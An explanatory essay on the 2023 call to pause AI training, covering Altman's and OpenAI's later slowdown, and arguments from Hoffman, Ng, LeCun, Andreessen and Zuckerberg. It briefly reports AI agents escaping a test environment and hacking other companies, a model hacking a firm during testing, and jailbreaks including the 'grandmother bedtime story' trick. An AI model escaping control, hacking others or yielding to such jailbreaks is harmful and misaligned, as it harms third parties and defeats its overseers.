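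But FLI had asked for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Altman was answering about a model called GPT-5. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable than GPT-4 and aware of events up to April 2023, so it must have done some of the training after the letter came out, probably during the six months. Whether the pause would have covered GPT-4 Turbo depends on whether "more powerful" means more capable or trained with more computation, and this vagueness, which Altman had complained about, worked in OpenAI's favour.

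Google had more to lose from a pause than OpenAI did. Pichai announced on 10 May that Google's next model, Gemini, was already in training. The Decoder expected it to give Google the most powerful AI system to date later that year, since OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Google unveiled Gemini in December and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests Google used. Gemini's training run is the clearest example of one that the pause would have interrupted, though it is unclear whether it had begun by 31 March, when Pichai discussed the letter on Hard Fork.

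Anthropic was also planning a larger model. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had told investors about a future model, "Claude-Next", that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months and to need about 10²⁵ operations to train the model. The report does not show that training started before September. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, both released in July, were generally weaker than GPT-4. FLI seems to have been right that very few companies were in a position to go beyond GPT-4.

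In May 2024 OpenAI said it had recently begun training its "next frontier model", which it did not name. This may have been GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, more than two years after the letter. By then the name covered what Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called "a new family of models", so there may be no single date on which GPT-5's training began. This timeline is consistent with what Altman told the Senate.

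### Altman on slowing down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Altman himself was talking about slowing AI development. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* called for an international organisation to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early July that Altman had proposed a body to protect laboratories from commercial pressure to race unsafely. One of his models was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had also mentioned to the Senate in 2023. He admitted then that the idea sounded naive, but argued that America's power over the companies and the supply of advanced chips could make it workable.

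Later in July, a serious security incident at OpenAI made the question more urgent. Semafor reported that Altman called it the first he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. He said on another podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities. At the end of the month, he told reporters in Washington that he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He thought slowing down was "in everyone's interest", Axios reported.

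In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were still on hold. Smaller runs and product work continued. In an interview for Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), Altman said the company had seen "various degrees of misalignment" in its research and that it was "a good time to slow down".

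This was close to the kind of pause he had described to Hawley, which would begin when a company found a problem. It was also more specific than FLI's request, because OpenAI could name the runs it was holding back. But it covered only OpenAI, which decided for itself when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, "but neither is stopping".

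In September Altman told Axios (2026) that progress on alignment and safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. He went further in an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), saying that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case. Marcus, who signed the pause letter, had asked in 2023 for safety cases before deployment but not before training.

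Altman still had not said how fast was too fast, or who would decide whether a safety case was good enough. In *AI policy window*, published that month, OpenAI promised to push for global standards on "when and how development should slow or stop".

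## Why stop? Hoffman, the cost of delay and the quarrel over motives

Reid Hoffman thought slowing AI down would itself do harm, by keeping useful technology from people who needed it and by delaying the work of making AI safe. His objection was more fundamental than Altman's because FLI could not have answered it by wording the letter better.

### What Hoffman said, and when

Hoffman criticised the letter on CNBC on 5 April 2023, a week after its release (Reddy, *LinkedIn Cofounder Criticizes Elon Musk For Stance On AI Tech*, 2023). According to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*, he thought many parts of it were well intentioned but others amounted to "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up". He also called slowing down "less safe", arguing that larger models had so far been easier to align with human interests.

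That summer Hoffman criticized Musk by name in *Prepare for where AI is headed next*, an episode of his podcast Masters of Scale. He said Musk had signed the letter while hiring people and buying computing power as fast as he could, which was "not intellectually honest". He thought many of the other signatories meant well but were "kind of foolish". When he asked a couple of them what they expected to happen, they told him that everyone would pause, and he replied, "Have you met human beings, right?"

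Hoffman's best-known phrases date from September, when the six months were nearly over. On 13 September, at the CogX festival in London, he called a blanket pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist", as Prakash reported in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development* (2023). He resented the suggestion that only people who wanted a pause cared about humanity, according to City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’*. On 22 September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported his charge that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling". He thought they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed.

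Hoffman supported some government oversight. In December he praised President Biden's executive order, which made developers report safety tests, as "exactly the kind of approach we should be taking" (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*).

### Others who argued from the benefits

Andrew Ng had made a similar case on the letter's first day. Fortune (2023) reported that he called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and pointed to new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food. On 7 April he and Yann LeCun of Meta held an online discussion, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. Ng said that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all the applications people were building, so a pause would hurt the people those applications helped.

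LeCun said the letter smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate AI products and leave research alone, since research produces the knowledge that makes products safer. His warning from history was the Ottoman Empire, which he said had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. (Historians dispute how far the sultans really banned printing.)

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was gentler. He told Mathews (2023), in *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*, that he respected the signatories and understood their anxiety about systems nobody could fully explain. But he called the pause "a very ill-defined request" and would have preferred "an acceleration of research and development". He also thought six months was too short to make much difference.

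The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went furthest. On 6 June he published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in which he told people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, 2023). He wrote that AI could "make everything we care about better", a phrase his firm, a16z, repeated in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023). In its summary of the essay, the firm described the real threat as a failure to pursue "global AI dominance" aggressively enough.

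### What a delay would have cost

Hoffman's remarks from 2023 add up to this argument:

1. AI will bring very large benefits, so people suffer while they wait for it.
2. Developers learn to make AI safe by building and using it, so a pause delays safety too.
3. A letter will not make everyone stop. Conscientious developers will slow down and the others will gain ground.
4. So a pause does more harm than good.

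The claim that few laboratories would stop weakens the claim that a pause would make people suffer, because a pause that every laboratory ignores delays nothing. In fact, they all ignored the letter. Hoffman's argument works best if some leading laboratories stop and others carry on, which is why FLI had asked all of them to stop.

Hoffman's favourite example was a medical assistant on every smartphone. He said that fewer than a billion of the world's 8 billion people have access to a doctor. That figure is probably too low, since the World Health Organization estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full coverage of essential health services in 2021, but the need is large. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman confronts the AI critics* (autumn 2023), he accused vocal critics of causing "thousands to millions of human beings to suffer" by delaying such an assistant.

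But in the same conversation Hoffman said that AI could already diagnose a child's rash from a photograph. Companies were holding the ability back because of medical regulation and legal liability, and FLI's pause would have changed neither. It would also have left GPT-4 in use, so companies could have spent the six months building medical assistants with it. The pause would have delayed only what a more powerful model could add.

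Hoffman could reply that a delay now also postpones later benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will one day save 2 million lives a year. If the pause makes AI reach that point six months late, about 1 million people die whom it would have saved, even if GPT-4's immediate successor would have saved nobody. The loss would be smaller if laboratories made up some of the lost time, which they might, because the proposed pause allowed them to keep buying chips and doing other research.

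FLI was worried about a much larger loss. If an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 8,000 would save 1 million lives on average, enough to offset the harm from the delay. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, but by this calculation the harm from delay seems to matter less than whether a pause would have lowered the risk at all or, as Hoffman believed, raised it.

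Ng also thought the pause would achieve very little, because AI that matched human abilities might be 30 to 50 years away. He argued that six months was too short to help with safety but long enough to do real harm. He could hold both views only because he thought the benefits were close and the danger was distant. That position was easier to defend in 2023 than in 2026, when Anthropic was warning that AI might soon build its own successors.

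### Cars without seat belts

At CogX, Hoffman compared AI to the car. "When we built the car, we didn't know about safety belts," he said, in Business Insider's fuller version of the quote. He said carmakers didn't know about crumple zones either, and that if people had refused to drive until cars had all these things, his audience would have arrived "in horses and carriages".

Car makers did learn from accidents, but slowly. More than a million Americans had died on the roads by the end of 1951, and the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. The comparison also fits the letter poorly, because FLI asked AI developers to wait six months before training more powerful systems and to work on safety in the meantime, while people could keep using the existing ones.

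Horvitz gave a better example of learning from use. Microsoft had tested its Bing chatbot in-house and then released it to a limited number of people. Some of them kept conversations going for hours to make it misbehave, pushing it in ways that Microsoft's own testers had not. This is good evidence that developers need outside users, but Microsoft could have kept learning from them during the pause.

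Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them and can correct the cause. Engineers can redesign a car after a crash kills a few people, but an AI system that escaped human control, as FLI feared, might not leave anyone able to correct it.

Ng accepted this distinction, so he and FLI disagreed mainly about whether AI was more like cars or pathogens. He thought the biologists at Asilomar had been right to take precautions, because a pathogen can escape and no government can switch it off. He saw AI as different because a government can order companies to shut down their servers, and he thought an AI that could outwit all of humanity was implausible for decades to come.

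Later events support both sides. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked other companies, which makes escape look less remote than Ng thought. But people survived the accident and OpenAI changed its plans afterwards, much as Hoffman would have predicted. Ng's off switch also has a limit, because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Horvitz had already told Mathews that companies could not easily control AI by agreeing to stop things, because open-source versions were spreading.

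Hoffman's claim that larger models are safer is easier to check. He cited a trick in which a user gets a model to explain hacking by asking for the bedtime stories a grandmother used to tell about it, and he expected larger models to be much harder to fool. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. However, OpenAI had spent six months on safety after training GPT-4, so the improvement also supports taking time. Size has not solved the problem, as Lichtenberg (2026) shows in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, which reports that in June 2026 the discovery of a jailbreak, a way round a model's restrictions, led the US government to force Anthropic to withdraw two models far more capable than GPT-4.

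### Who stood to gain

Hoffman's suspicion of Musk turned out to have some basis. Musk had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost three weeks before the letter's release. The press found out in mid-April, after Hoffman's CNBC interview. Because the pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, a new company could have spent the six months catching up while OpenAI paused.

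But Inflection AI, the chatbot company that Hoffman had co-founded with Mustafa Suleyman, had no model as good as GPT-4 either. Hoffman had also invested early in OpenAI and sat on its board until March 2023, leaving before the letter came out. Dastin's *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board* (2023) reported that he left to avoid conflicts of interest as he backed more AI companies. The departure may not have been his choice, since Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman had insisted on it. He was still on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, according to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*.

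Prakash reported that Gates also invested in Inflection, as part of a group including Microsoft and Nvidia that put in $1.3 billion in June 2023. Andreessen sat on Meta's board while investing in rival start-ups. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) cited governance experts who thought some directors with such conflicts should step down.

The last column of this table is a rough judgement of how a pause that everyone obeyed would have affected each person's business interests.

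| Person | View of the pause | Main interest in 2023 | Likely effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Signed | X.AI, a new competitor | Helpful: time to catch up |
| Hoffman | Against | Inflection, OpenAI, Microsoft | Mixed |
| Gates | Doubtful | Microsoft, Inflection | Mixed |
| LeCun | Against | Employed by Meta, whose models trailed GPT-4 | Possibly helpful |
| Horvitz | Against | Employed by Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI | Harmful |
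| Ng | Against | Landing AI, which helps companies use AI | Small |
| Andreessen | Against | Meta's board, AI start-ups | Mixed |

If people had simply followed their companies' interests, LeCun might have signed. The table does not rule out bias, though, since all of them also stood to gain more generally from public enthusiasm for AI.

When Hoffman said he could see "better safety patterns ahead", he was relying partly on insider knowledge. His financial interest gave listeners who couldn't check that knowledge a reason to discount the claim. But anyone can test his argument about cars without knowing what he owns. Similarly, Musk's AI company does not show that a pause was a bad idea, but it does suggest that he might have been reluctant to stop once his own models caught up with GPT-4. That reluctance would have made a pause agreement harder to maintain.

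Andreessen (2023) explained the motives of AI's critics by comparing them to the "Baptists and Bootleggers" of Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported Prohibition out of conviction, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling illegal alcohol. He thought that some critics sincerely feared AI, while others, including some AI executives, wanted regulation that would keep out competitors. The comparison may fit a licensing system for AI quite well, but it fits a six-month pause less well because the leading companies would have lost the most.

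### Why people signed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides the best evidence about the signatories' motives. The students used interviews and questionnaires to ask 37 experts among the early signatories why they had signed. Many neither expected a pause nor particularly wanted one, and many were not mainly worried about human extinction. All thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators or alert the public.

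So Hoffman was partly right that the letter was a signal. But the signatories said they meant it to change what other people did, whereas virtue signalling is meant to make the sender look good. The study can't rule out the second motive, because people rarely admit to it, and the 37 experts who agreed to take part may not represent the thousands who signed. Their answers also don't establish Musk's motives.

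FLI's leaders described a similar purpose. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Max Tegmark said his key goal had been to make people "feel safe having the conversation" about slowing down. Hoffman's complaint that the authors had alienated developers is a more serious criticism of this goal than the charge of virtue signalling, though many developers had signed the letter.

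Anthony Aguirre gave FLI's side in the Axios article that carried Hoffman's complaint. He said that a rush towards "fundamental disruption" might not be a race worth winning, and that the public did not want "runaway technologies". He also pointed out that China required approval for products such as chatbots, which he took as proof that governments can slow AI releases if they want to. This answers the claim that nobody can slow AI down, but to answer Hoffman's point about people who need AI's benefits, Aguirre would have had to argue that those benefits were worth waiting for.

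### Hoffman and Zuckerberg in 2025 and 2026

Hoffman made much the same accusation against Musk in April 2025 as he had over the letter. He said that Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company "while he's accelerating his own efforts" at xAI, as Jones reported in *Reid Hoffman* (2025).

In June 2026 Hoffman objected to the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Lichtenberg reports that he called the government's approach "autocratic willy-nilly", though he acknowledged there might be a legitimate security reason for it. He wanted predictable rules, which is consistent with his praise for Biden's order. By then he had invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, and was due to leave Microsoft's board at the end of the year.

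Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the main case against slowing down that summer. He published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, the same week that employees of the leading laboratories, including Meta AI's chief scientist, asked for the option to take more time. He wrote that the question was whether superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would be "restricted to a few institutions" or become "a tool that empowers everyone", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

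He explained his reasons more fully in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court without deserving to, but the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He said the same of computer security, since defenders with powerful AI can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. In his view, safety would come from a balance of power, and restricting what people can do with AI would upset it.

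This argument differs from Hoffman's because it would apply even if delay harmed nobody. It works where defenders can keep up with attackers, as two lawyers can. It works less well for biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. Zuckerberg admitted that this risk called for "additional humility". Even on computer security, the evidence was mixed. He could point to Hugging Face, which had used open models to repair weaknesses after an attack, but CNN reported in August that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company during testing.

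Zuckerberg planned to offer everyone a free version and auction additional computing power, so those who could pay would still have more power than those who couldn't. Meta also had a commercial interest in wide distribution. Fortune (2026) reported that the company released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that can run on a personal computer, that August.

A pause in training also does not take AI away from anyone. People keep the models they have, and the leading companies stop building stronger ones that they might keep to themselves. Zuckerberg's argument applies more directly to rules about who may use a model. But he did want laboratories to give the government early versions of new models during training, so that it could find and fix security problems. He thought this could make AI safer "without slowing the pace of model innovation".
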